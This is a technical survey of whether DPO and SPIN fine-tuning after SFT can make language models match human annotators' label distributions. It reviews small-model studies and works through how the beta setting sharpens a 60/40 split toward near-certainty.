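DPO has no direct signal to make a good answer more likely if the data never contain it. Pan and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the probability of an answer outside the data stays exactly the same during DPO. This is too strong, because in their proof each answer's probability can move independently, whereas real probabilities must sum to 1. In the example from Yin and colleagues, an answer that appeared in no pair became more likely.

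Under the same ideal conditions, SFT also reaches *p*, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of human answers. With the fine-tuned model already at *p*, the ratio *p/q* would be 1 everywhere and DPO would not change the model. So in theory the recipe has the same target as SFT, and it can help only to the extent that SFT has not reached it.

### Other sources of rejected answers

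Many projects that use DPO take their rejected answers from a source other than the model itself. *q* then differs from the reference model, so the reference model no longer cancels out of the formula. The table applies the formula to the forum post, with beta set to 1. The "different model" is made up and answers "toxic" 20% of the time, "harmless" 20% and "unsure" 60%.

| Source of the rejected answer | "Toxic" | "Harmless" | "Unsure" |
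|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A random label other than the human's | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Samples from a different model | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Another annotator from the same group | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The reference model's top label every time | not fixed | 0 | not fixed |

Only the first row recovers the human shares. A random wrong label is the easiest to program, but it makes *q* the same for every label, so the result is the reference model multiplied by *p*. This distorts the shares even when SFT has worked perfectly. If people split 60/40 between two labels and the fine-tuned model already matches them, pairing each human label with the opposite one moves the model to 69/31, whereas sampling the rejected label from the model leaves it at 60/40.

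The last row is the most worrying, because taking the top answer is a common default. Doing so makes "harmless" the rejected answer in every pair, so DPO pushes its probability towards 0, although 30% of the annotators chose it.

If the rejected answer comes from another human annotator, the chosen and rejected answers have the same source, and training does not change the model. Such pairs are useful only if the chosen answers come from one particular person whom the model should imitate.

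When the rejected answers come from a different model, the trained model learns whatever separates the two sources. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on tutoring in African languages, took its chosen answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones from small Llama and Gemma models. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) controlled the difference more closely by having GPT-4o write a slightly worse version of a good answer, based on a randomly drawn type of error, such as a factual inaccuracy, a logical flaw or too much detail. The developers therefore knew what each pair should teach. To use this method for annotation, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as an error, which is what annotators disagree about on disputed items.

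### Self-play fine-tuning

The best-known version of the recipe is Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They describe it as a game. One player learns to score answers so that those from the training data score higher than those the model wrote in the previous round. The opponent then tries to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. The opponent's problem has an exact solution, and it turns out to be the network that the first player has just trained, so each round needs only one training run. Writing $\pi_t$ for the model after round *t*, *y* for the human answer and *y′* for an answer sampled from $\pi_t$, the loss is

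$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of beta. Unlike DPO, SPIN replaces both the rejected answers and the reference model after every round. It also allows other loss functions, as long as they are convex and decreasing.

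Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model matches the data. If $\pi_t$ already equals *p*, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, so any margin the new model creates is positive as often as it is negative and averages 0. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss then can't be lower than $\ell(0)$, the loss from changing nothing. If $\pi_t$ differs from *p*, the formula for the ideal result gives a next model proportional to $\pi_t\,(p/\pi_t)^{1/\lambda}$, which differs from $\pi_t$.

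So training stops changing the model only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. The proof doesn't show that training reaches that point, and the experiments didn't meet the proof's conditions. From the second round on, the rejected answers included those from the previous round, so they no longer came from the reference model alone.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Its score on school-level maths problems improved most, from 26.8 to 39.0, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 60.9 to 60.0. From the same starting point, another pass of SFT over the same dialogues lowered the average to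 57.2, and ordinary DPO on about 62,000 new pairs judged by GPT-4 raised it to 61.3.

In early 2024 these were striking numbers for a method that needed no new data, but they are weak evidence about imitating people. The paper calls the chosen answers human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so Zephyr learned to write more like ChatGPT. In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel and invented precise percentages. The chosen answer began by saying that it had no access to current data, then named buses as the usual choice. After one round of SPIN, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. That is surely a better answer, but it also follows a habit of the models that wrote the chosen answers. The benchmarks are also limited as evidence because they measure ability and have no human label distribution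 to match.

Later attempts to run SPIN found smaller and less steady gains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, started from the same Zephyr model, while Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, started from Mistral-7B without SFT. Both used ten benchmarks, so only the changes within each column are comparable:

| Average score | Original SPIN | Later run on Zephyr | Later run on Mistral |
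|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.1 | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| Round 1 | 60.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| Round 2 | 62.1 | 39.8 | 47.8 |
| Round 3 | 63.0 | 41.1 | 49.3 |
| Round 4 | 63.2 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Round 5 | not run | 40.6 | 48.6 |

The two later papers have mostly the same authors, who had little incentive to tune SPIN well because each paper promotes a replacement for it. Still, both runs peak in the third round and then decline.

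Both papers attribute this to the identical pairs. They argue that once the model's answers match the chosen ones, the loss is constant and every model is optimal. This is true of a single identical pair, but not necessarily of the whole dataset. If people and the model both spread their answers over several labels in the same proportions, many pairs still contain two different answers, and the proof above shows that leaving the model unchanged is then optimal. The argument does apply when the model has become nearly certain of one answer per item, because few informative pairs remain and little keeps the training stable.

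Wang, Sun and colleagues' second finding is harder to dismiss. In nearly half of the training samples they examined, the chosen answer had a higher implicit reward than the model's own answer but was less likely. Their replacement method drops the reference model from the loss and adds to each pair a third answer, which the model wrote before any self-play.

Xie's spreadsheet study is closer to annotation, since the answers are short and usually either right or wrong. Plain SPIN raised exact matches with the reference formula from 68.2% to 70.6%, but performance started to fall after the first round. DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 reached 72.2%, so actually comparing the answers helped. Xie attributes the decline to correct alternatives, since SUM(A1:A5) may be the chosen answer for one table and the rejected answer for another. To address this, Xie ran every formula and gave full weight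 to rejected formulas that produced the wrong result, but at most a quarter of that weight to those that were written differently and produced the right result. This version reached 74.9% over four rounds.

Annotation has no such check, because one can't execute a label such as "toxic" and see whether it gives the right result. A minority label also differs in meaning from the majority label. To reproduce the label distribution, the model has to learn how often each label occurs.

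### Which side of the pair matters more

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. Their formula suggests why. With beta at 1 and rejected answers from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers, so it can only be as good as those answers. Rejected answers matter less because two quite different sources of them can give almost the same ratio *p/q* wherever *p* is large. They do matter if they are nearly the same as the chosen answers, because the model then has little to learn from the pair.

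To test this, they ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, with beta at 0.1. Each prompt had five answers, which a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked. The clearest results come from 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and from AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark that measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over those of a fixed competitor. The score before DPO was 12.7.

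| What varied | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer, with the best answer always chosen | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| Chosen answer, with the worst answer always rejected | 25.8 | 36.5 |

Further runs tested the quality of the chosen answer separately from the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added about 1.

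The paper's results don't support its claim that scores rise with the quality of the chosen answer on every benchmark. On school maths, changing the chosen answer moved the score by 1.8 points, the same as changing the rejected answer. The main result therefore holds for chatbot answers rated by a judge model, but less clearly elsewhere.

A case more relevant to the recipe is DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers that always come from the current model. Pan and colleagues show that for small beta this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers, with a weak pull towards the reference model. Because a model's probabilities always sum to 1, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over answers sampled from the model itself. At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the rejected answers contribute nothing on average, and the first update is an SFT update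 multiplied by beta/2. In their experiments, continued SFT and this form of DPO finished within a point of each other in nine out of ten comparisons.

This seems to conflict with SPIN, where more SFT made Zephyr worse but the first round of self-play made it better. The two setups differ in at least two ways. Pan and colleagues used prompts that the model had not seen during SFT, whereas SPIN reused SFT prompts. SPIN also kept its rejected answers fixed throughout each round, so their effects stopped cancelling out once the model had changed. The annotation recipe resembles SPIN on both counts, since it reuses the human answers from SFT and samples once per round.

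DPO can also make a model better than the chosen answers it trains on. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, with chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from an even weaker one. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than a model trained on preference data from much stronger models. The formula allows for this because, when the rejected answers are worse than the reference model's own, *p/q* favours better answers, and multiplying the reference model by it can produce a model that is better than the chosen answers.

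It is fine for a chatbot to go beyond the chosen answers, but a model meant to reproduce a 60/30/10 split among annotators should stop when it reaches that split. Whether it does depends on *q*. With identical human labels on the chosen side, the model's share of "toxic" labels for the forum post ended at 60% when the rejected labels came from the model itself and at 51% when they were random. The advice to worry mainly about the chosen answers therefore doesn't apply to label distributions, where every label's share matters.

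## What have experiments with small models found?

Few published studies have applied this method to annotation. The closest ones differ from it in the source of the rejected answers, the starting model or the task. The experiment that follows it most closely uses Shakespeare's sonnets as the human answers, not annotations.

### Choosing between two labels

The simplest case is a yes-or-no label. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They used the version with 124 million parameters, about a 65th of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 283,011 items and measured its accuracy on another 40,430. The chosen answer was the dataset's label and the rejected answer was the opposite label,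 regardless of what the model would have said.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model raised accuracy by 0.18 points, or about 73 items out of 40,430. Feng and Yang ran each version once and say they can't call the differences significant. They also chose the best pass, learning rate and beta using the same items on which they report results, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. The amount of data made a much larger difference. Training with SFT alone on ten times as many examples raised accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%.

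DPO's gain was larger with LoRA than when all the weights were trained. With LoRA, SFT reached only 87.70%, and DPO raised this to 88.48%. This fits the theoretical result that DPO can help only to the extent that SFT does not already match the human labels.

It may seem odd that DPO alone did almost as well as SFT, but with two labels the two methods are nearly the same. The loss that Feng and Yang print leaves out the reference model. If the chosen label has probability *p*, the other has 1 − *p*, and with beta at 1 the loss becomes

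$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\log p$$

which is exactly the SFT loss. Feng and Yang set beta to 0.2, which changes how much weight each item gets. The rejected label still adds no information, because once the chosen label is "yes" the rejected one has to be "no".

*Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of pair for a more subjective question. Its dataset, HateWiC, has about 4,000 example sentences from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Three people judged whether a particular word in each sentence was hateful. None objected to "How are you, you old bugger?", but two found "fool" hateful in a sentence about a village fool who throws his own shoes down a well.

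The study started from two public versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit the available hardware. The "SFT model" had been through general SFT only, and the "instruct model" had been through SFT and then RLHF. Neither had been trained on HateWiC annotations before DPO, so the study doesn't test DPO as a second step after SFT on the same human labels.

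On the majority label, the SFT model's macro F1 barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.762, while the instruct model's rose from 0.640 to 0.689. Most of that gain came from the "hateful" label, where F1 rose from 0.517 to 0.602. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the instruct model's earlier training had made it less likely to label anything hateful, which seems plausible. DPO partly corrected this, but the instruct model still did worse than the SFT model had before any HateWiC training. An older BERT-based method had already reached 0.78 accuracy on this dataset, slightly above the best Llama model's 0.763.

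### Predicting how many annotators agree

The second task in the same study relates more closely to label distributions. The model had to estimate how many annotators would find the word hateful, by answering "all", "most", "half", "few" or "none". With three annotators, two votes count as "most" and one as "few". The chosen answer was a sentence with the correct quantifier, and the rejected answer was the same sentence with a wrong one. Loftus and colleagues decided in advance which wrong quantifier to pair with each correct one, and none of the rejected answers came from the model.

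They split the data into ten parts and rotated them, so that every item served once as a test item. The averages were these:

| Model | Macro F1 before DPO | Macro F1 after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.390 | 0.376 |
| Instruct model | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.382 | 0.387 |
| Always answering "none" | 0.124 | – | 0.330 | – |

Loftus and colleagues conclude that DPO improves this task for instruction-tuned models.

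The DPO model answered 22 more of the 3,845 items correctly, while the SFT model answered 54 fewer. The DPO model's macro F1 gain of 0.003 is too small to count as evidence that DPO helped, and the SFT model's macro F1 fell by ten times as much.

Checks by Loftus and colleagues show how easily such a gain can appear by chance. On the first of the ten test parts, the instruct model seemed to improve by 0.028, nine times the average over all ten. They used that part, about 390 items, to try three other wordings of the prompt. With simpler language, both models got slightly worse after DPO. When "always", "often" and "rarely" replaced the quantifiers, the SFT model rose from 0.179 to 0.234 and the instruct model did not change. With both changes, both models improved a little. The researchers take this to mean that the benefit depends on the wording of the prompt, but with so few items it could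 just as well be noise.

The counts of right and wrong answers in the paper also make it possible to work out how often each model used each quantifier:

| Source of the answers | All | Most | Few | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 25% | 22% | 20% | 33% |
| SFT model before DPO | 1% | 20% | 16% | 63% |
| SFT model after DPO | 1% | 13% | 12% | 74% |
| Instruct model before DPO | 1% | 25% | 31% | 43% |
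| Instruct model after DPO | 2% | 27% | 23% | 48% |

The total variation distance between the SFT model's row and the annotators' row grew from 0.30 to 0.41. For the instruct model, it hardly changed, going from 0.24 to 0.23. This is an easy test, since a model could get the overall shares right and still label individual sentences wrongly.

All three annotators found the word hateful in a quarter of the sentences, yet the models almost never answered "all". The choice of preference pairs probably contributed. Loftus and colleagues avoided pairing "all" with "most" because they reasoned that "all" logically includes "most". So no pair trained the models to prefer "all" to "most", although answering "most" instead of "all" was the instruct model's most common mistake on those sentences. It answered "most" for 431 of the 971 before DPO and for 435 afterwards. If the rejected answers had been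 sampled from the model, as in the recipe, many of the pairs for these sentences would have had "most" as the rejected answer.

An accuracy of 39% is a little less bad than it looks, because three annotators give only a rough estimate of what people in general think. If exactly half of all people would find a word hateful, three people drawn at random would produce "few" and "most" 37.5% of the time each, so even a perfect predictor would usually be wrong about that item. The study has no human baseline to show how high a score is possible. It also has no model trained on the HateWiC labels with SFT, so it can't show whether DPO uses those labels better or worse than SFT would.

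### Writing what people write

Written answers leave much more room for the model to differ from people. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, studied two kinds of text that teachers produce. The first was feedback on school essays, consisting of 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers attached to passages they had marked. This is annotation in the ordinary sense. The second was a set of 1,477 maths problems from a published curriculum, which aren't annotations. For both, the preference pairs used the human text as the chosen answer and a model's text for the same prompt as the rejected one. Tan and colleagues don't specify which model wrote the rejected texts.

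Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on half of the maths units and half of the essay assignments, then tested the models on the rest. They present SFT and DPO as alternatives and don't mention running one after the other. They wanted to know whether the models' output is as varied as the teachers'.

One of their measures is Self-BLEU, which shows how much a set of texts repeats its own wording. It is based on BLEU, which compares two texts by the share of single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences in one that also occur in the other. For example, if "Find the area of the circle" is compared with "Find the perimeter of the circle", five of the six words match, as do three of the five two-word sequences and one of the four three-word sequences. The BLEU score is the cube root of the product of these three shares, which here is 0.5. The score is lowered if the first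 text is shorter than the second. Self-BLEU is the average score over pairs of texts in the set, so higher values mean more repetition.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. A separate network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the score is how similar these lists are on average.

| Source | Maths, Self-BLEU | Maths, embedding | Feedback, Self-BLEU | Feedback, embedding |
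|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.394 | 0.347 | 0.270 | 0.246 |
| Llama, prompt only | 0.771 | 0.528 | 0.504 | 0.368 |
| Llama, SFT | 0.680 | 0.426 | 0.549 | 0.288 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.489 | 0.458 | 0.673 | 0.341 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 0.931 | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.312 |
| Qwen, SFT | 0.862 | 0.569 | 0.433 | 0.249 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.760 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.304 |

Averaged over both models and both tasks, the DPO models' output was 81.9% more homogeneous than the human texts on Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, and 37.6% more on embedding similarity, which measures closeness in meaning. With a prompt alone, the same models were about 104% and 64% above the human level, so DPO closed part of the gap. Tan and colleagues give 78.3% and 30.0% for SFT, but their own scores average about 90% on Self-BLEU. On the scores in the table, DPO is slightly closer than SFT to the human level on Self-BLEU,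 while SFT is closer on embedding similarity.

The effect of DPO also differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. Llama's maths problems became much more varied after DPO, while its essay comments became more repetitive than they had been with no training.

Problems with more varied wording didn't vary more in what they asked students to do. Tan and colleagues sorted the maths problems by task. "Compute" means working out an answer, such as solving an equation, and "construct" means producing something like a graph, a table or an expression. Compute problems made up about 49% of the human set but 81% of what the models wrote from a prompt. Together, the two types made up 96% of the models' problems both before and after training, with SFT and DPO pooled. The other seven types, which include finding the mistake in another student's reasoning, made up the remaining 4%.

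Taken alone, the wording measure, Self-BLEU, would give the misleading impression that Llama had learned through DPO to vary its maths problems as people do. When Tan and colleagues replaced all names and numbers with placeholders, so that "3 apples" and "5 apples" counted as the same, Llama's problems after DPO had a Self-BLEU of 0.615, compared with 0.602 for the human problems.

Llama also generated more faulty maths problems after DPO. The share that were solvable fell from 93% to 76%, and the share that were understandable fell from 96% to 82%. Qwen's solvable share fell only from 98% to 96%. Tan and colleagues excluded unacceptable texts from the variety scores, so those scores describe only the acceptable ones.

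For the essay comments, the DPO loss collapsed almost as soon as training began. Tan and colleagues attribute this to teachers' comments differing so much in style from a model's that the network could tell chosen comments from rejected ones without learning anything about judging essays. DPO makes ever smaller updates on pairs it has already separated, so further training changed the model little. The mix of comments stayed close to what prompting alone produced. With prompting alone, 56% of the comments from all the models in the study were direct corrections, compared with 25% of the teachers' comments.

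SFT on the same comments changed the mix of comment types a great deal, but overshot. The SFT model asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments in the training data, and it used more praise and more criticism than teachers do. It also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers. It often used stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?", which sound like a teacher but can be attached to almost any sentence. Only 75% of its comments were accurate, compared with 81% to 82% for the DPO models.

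That accuracy figure probably slightly understates how well SFT worked. The judges were other language models, and they passed only 89% of the real teachers' comments. They tended to reject brief corrections like "comma after to" and friendly remarks without advice. A model that had learned to comment like a teacher would lose marks for the same reasons.

The training settings are another reason for caution. DPO on the maths problems was a single pass with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 32 pairs per update and a beta of 0.1. With one pair for each of about 740 problems (half of 1,477), the whole run would have been about 23 updates. For the essay comments, Tan and colleagues first tried twice that learning rate, two passes and a beta of 0.2, but training was unstable and the models produced malformed text. They then used one pass at the lower rate. SFT on the comments had two passes and a learning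 rate twenty times as high, so it isn't surprising that SFT changed the models more. The results come from light DPO training on small datasets, so they don't show the best that DPO could do with the same pairs.

#### Sonnets and replies to hate speech

The sonnet experiment by Feng and Yang comes closest to the full recipe. They first trained GPT-2 with SFT on 131 of Shakespeare's sonnets. The model then saw the first three lines of a sonnet and wrote the remaining eleven, with Shakespeare's ending as the chosen answer and the model's own as the rejected one. The one clear departure from the recipe is that they selected the rejected answer rather than using an ordinary sample. They drew ten endings, discarded those too far from the original or too close to it, and kept the worst of the rest.

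They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO raised the score by 0.19 when it used 97 pairs from the sonnets already used in SFT. It raised the score by 0.28 when half the sonnets went to SFT and the other half supplied 65 pairs. Keeping up to five rejected endings per sonnet expanded those 65 pairs to 325, but DPO then added nothing, and the best model was the one from before DPO. Changing the random seed moved the score by about 0.28 (one standard deviation), so none of these gains can be distinguished from noise.

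A more informative comparison, which Feng and Yang don't make, is between using the extra sonnets for SFT and using them for DPO. Subtracting the gains from the final scores gives 41.75 for SFT on all the sonnets and 41.46 for SFT on half of them. DPO on the other half then raised the second model's score to 41.74. The difference between 41.75 and 41.74 is within the noise, so the extra sonnets helped about equally either way. Pan and colleagues found something similar in much larger models, where DPO against the model's own current answers gave results close to those of SFT on the chosen answers.

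An earlier case looks better for DPO. In *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 to reply to hateful messages, for a competition in four languages. They don't give the model's size, but it fitted on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card. The chosen answers were the competition's reference replies. GPT-4o wrote the rejected ones, each a sentence or two supporting the hateful message, so the chosen and rejected answers took opposite sides.

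After SFT and then DPO, overlap with the reference replies, measured by ROUGE-L (based on the longest sequence of words in common), rose from 48.3 to 51.8 in English, from 25.6 to 30.9 in Basque and from 42.6 to 47.5 in Italian. In Spanish it fell from 45.6 to 45.3. Wadhwa and colleagues had already run SFT for much longer and kept the version that did best on separate data, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

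But their claim that the DPO model wins on every measure doesn't hold. In Spanish, a judge model also scored it below the SFT version. Its English replies grew about 40% longer. When they ran DPO on the instruct version of Llama 3, it got worse, so they entered that model in the competition without DPO. Loftus and colleagues saw the opposite, with the instruct model gaining more than the SFT model.

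### Telling a better answer from a worse one

The strongest result for DPO over SFT comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to build a model that could score other models' answers to legal questions. A good answer had to rest on the passages supplied with the question, and if the passages didn't contain the answer, a refusal was better than a guess.

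Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on 940 pairs of answers about the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria, combined with 1,600 pairs from a general collection. Four language models with 14 to 744 billion parameters, rather than people, wrote the legal answers. Another language model labelled them, and the answer in each pair that did better by a fixed set of rules became the chosen one. The DPO version learned from both answers in each pair, while the SFT version, trained with the same settings, learned only from the chosen answers.

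| Test | No training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pairs (373) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal pairs (156) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

DPO's lead is 12.4 points on the general pairs and 33.4 on the legal ones, far more than in any of the other studies. The percentages are the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, not the share of questions it answers correctly, so guessing would score 50%. DPO trains the model to do very nearly this, whereas SFT doesn't use the rejected answers. Franzone and colleagues offer the same explanation for the lead, but they didn't test what the trained models write.

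The difference is crucial for annotation. A model can pass this test and still almost always write something other than the human's comment, because the test depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Franzone and colleagues chose the settings by looking at DPO's scores on the general test itself, then used the same settings for SFT, which may have favoured DPO. But even the worst DPO setting they tried, with a slightly different training set, scored 69.4%, well above SFT's 60.3%, so DPO's advantage on this kind of test is surely real.

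The 33.4 points on the legal test are harder to interpret. Refusals are short and answers are long, so a model could often pick the right response by length alone. To prevent this, Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite refusals and rejected answers to match the chosen answers in length and structure. Their record of computing time lists Ministral-8B, the model they were training, as the rewriter. They rewrote both training and test pairs, so Ministral may partly have learned to recognise rewritten text.

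What the model learned did carry over to tests that don't involve rewriting. On yes-or-no questions about American housing law, it preferred "yes" almost every time before DPO and scored 54.2%, compared with 70.4% afterwards. It also gained 4.3 points on American bar exam questions, but there were only 117 of them, so that gain could be due to chance. Neither test has an SFT score, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on the rejected answers.

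In some annotation tasks, people choose the better of two texts, such as two chatbot replies. DPO is well suited to these tasks, and the pair test measures them directly. The pair test is only an indirect measure of how well a model assigns labels or writes comments.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Starting point | Rejected answers | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Yang, paraphrases | GPT-2 after SFT on the same labels | The opposite label | Accuracy 89.87% to 90.05% |
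| Feng and Yang, sonnets | GPT-2 after SFT on sonnets | The model's own endings, filtered | chrF up by 0 to 0.28 |
| Loftus and colleagues, majority label | Llama 3 8B, no training on these labels | The opposite label | Macro F1 up by 0.002 and 0.049 |
| Loftus and colleagues, agreement | The same | A fixed wrong quantifier | Macro F1 down by 0.031, up by 0.003 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Model-written texts | Self-BLEU from 104% to 82% above humans |
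| Wadhwa and colleagues | Llama 3 after SFT on the replies | GPT-4o's support for the hateful message | ROUGE-L up by 3.5 to 5.3 points in three languages, down by 0.3 in Spanish |
| Franzone and colleagues | Ministral-8B | Worse answers from larger models | Pair accuracy up by 15.9 and 35.3 points |

The scores are on different scales, so the last column can't be used to rank the studies. It does show that model size explains little of the variation in gains. Llama 3 and Ministral both have about 8 billion parameters, but one got almost nothing from DPO on the agreement task while the other improved greatly. The kind of test explains much more. DPO's gains were largest when the model had to rank the two sides of a pair, and small or uneven when it had to produce a label or a text.

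The gains from DPO also depend on how much the starting model had left to learn from the human answers. GPT-2 after full SFT gained 0.18 points on the paraphrases, and the weaker LoRA version gained 0.78. On the majority label, Llama's instruct model started far behind the SFT model and gained far more. The counterspeech study is an exception, since DPO still helped after long SFT. Its rejected texts argued the opposite side, which gave the model information that the chosen replies alone did not.

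Short training could plausibly explain the weak results of Tan and colleagues, but it is a less plausible explanation for those of Loftus and colleagues. Loftus and colleagues used a fortieth of the legal study's learning rate but made many more updates, roughly 11,600 for the SFT model compared with fewer than 500 for Ministral. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives results within a factor of two of each other. This is only a crude measure of how much training can change a model, but it suggests that the agreement task failed for some reason other than a lack of training.

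None of these studies measured how far a model's probabilities were from the human label distribution on each item. Loftus and colleagues came closest by asking for the share in words, but they had only three annotators behind each answer. Tan and colleagues compared whole collections of texts, which shows whether a model has the teachers' range but not whether it would respond to a given essay as they did. The item-by-item comparison would be straightforward with datasets like ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels per item, and would show directly whether DPO moves a model from 95/5 towards or away from a human split of 60/40.

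## Why can the objective itself miss the human distribution?

When annotators disagree, even perfect DPO training can leave a model far from the human distribution. The cases below use DPO's formulas, not experiments, to work out where such training leads. Unless noted otherwise, they assume unlimited data, a network that can give any item any probabilities, and training that continues until the loss can fall no further.

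*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits the gap between a trained model and people into two parts. The first comes from limited data, a limited network and unfinished optimisation, and may shrink as these improve. The second is the distance between people and the training objective's optimal solution, which remains however much data is used.

### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

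Suppose annotators split 60/40 between "toxic" and "harmless" on a post, and the fine-tuned model gives each label 50%. The human labels are the chosen answers, and the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the model. The optimum formula for such pairs multiplies each label's probability by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, so the ratio of "toxic" to "harmless" becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.6/0.5}{0.4/0.5}\right)^{1/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}$$

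With beta at 1, the ratio is 1.5 and the model reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. With beta at 0.1, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which gives a 98/2 split. This effect, called sharpening, turns a mild majority among people into near-certainty in the model. Pan and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.03 to 0.1, so the second case is typical. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) finds the same exponent when people compare answers directly, and notes that common settings raise their preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

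The exponent arises because beta scales DPO's implicit reward. At the optimum, that reward equals $\log(p/q)$ up to a constant, and $\log(p/q)$ is already the full correction the model needs. If beta is 0.1, the model has to make ten times that correction for the reward to reach $\log(p/q)$.

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities, make the overshoot easy to calculate. Write *h* for the human log-odds, *m* for the model's before DPO and *m′* for the model's afterwards. Then $m'=m+(h-m)/\beta$, and so

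$$m'-h=\left(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)(m-h)$$

DPO multiplies the model's error by $1-1/\beta$, which is 0 when $\beta$ is 1 and −9 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the share of "toxic" labels after DPO when 60% of human labels are "toxic".

| Model before DPO | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 65% | 60% | 55% | 18% |
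| 70% | 60% | 49% | 3% |

A model that already matches people doesn't change, whatever the beta. In the bottom rows, a model that starts slightly too sure of the majority label ends up strongly favouring the minority one, because the factor of −9 both reverses and enlarges the error. So the objective doesn't always favour the majority.

It also does not always make the model more certain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures concentration by the chance that two answers drawn from the same distribution agree, which is 52% for a 60/40 split and 97% for 98/2. The paper rightly avoids claiming that the optimum is always more concentrated than people's answers, since the 49/51 split in the bottom row is slightly less concentrated than 60/40.

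### Repeating the rounds

Further rounds may not correct the overshoot. If each round draws new rejected answers from the latest model, makes that model the reference and trains to the optimum, it multiplies the log-odds error by $1-1/\beta$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires beta to be above 0.5. With beta at 2, the error halves in each round. At exactly 0.5, the model in the example alternates forever between 69/31 and 50/50. At 0.1, the first round takes "toxic" from 50% to 98% and the second takes it to almost 0%.

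The theory behind SPIN gives the same update, with λ in place of beta. Chen and colleagues remark that the update tends to raise the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lower that of answers it gives too often. They conclude that the process naturally converges to the human distribution. The update moves in the right direction, but its steps can be too large, and they don't state the condition that λ must exceed 0.5.

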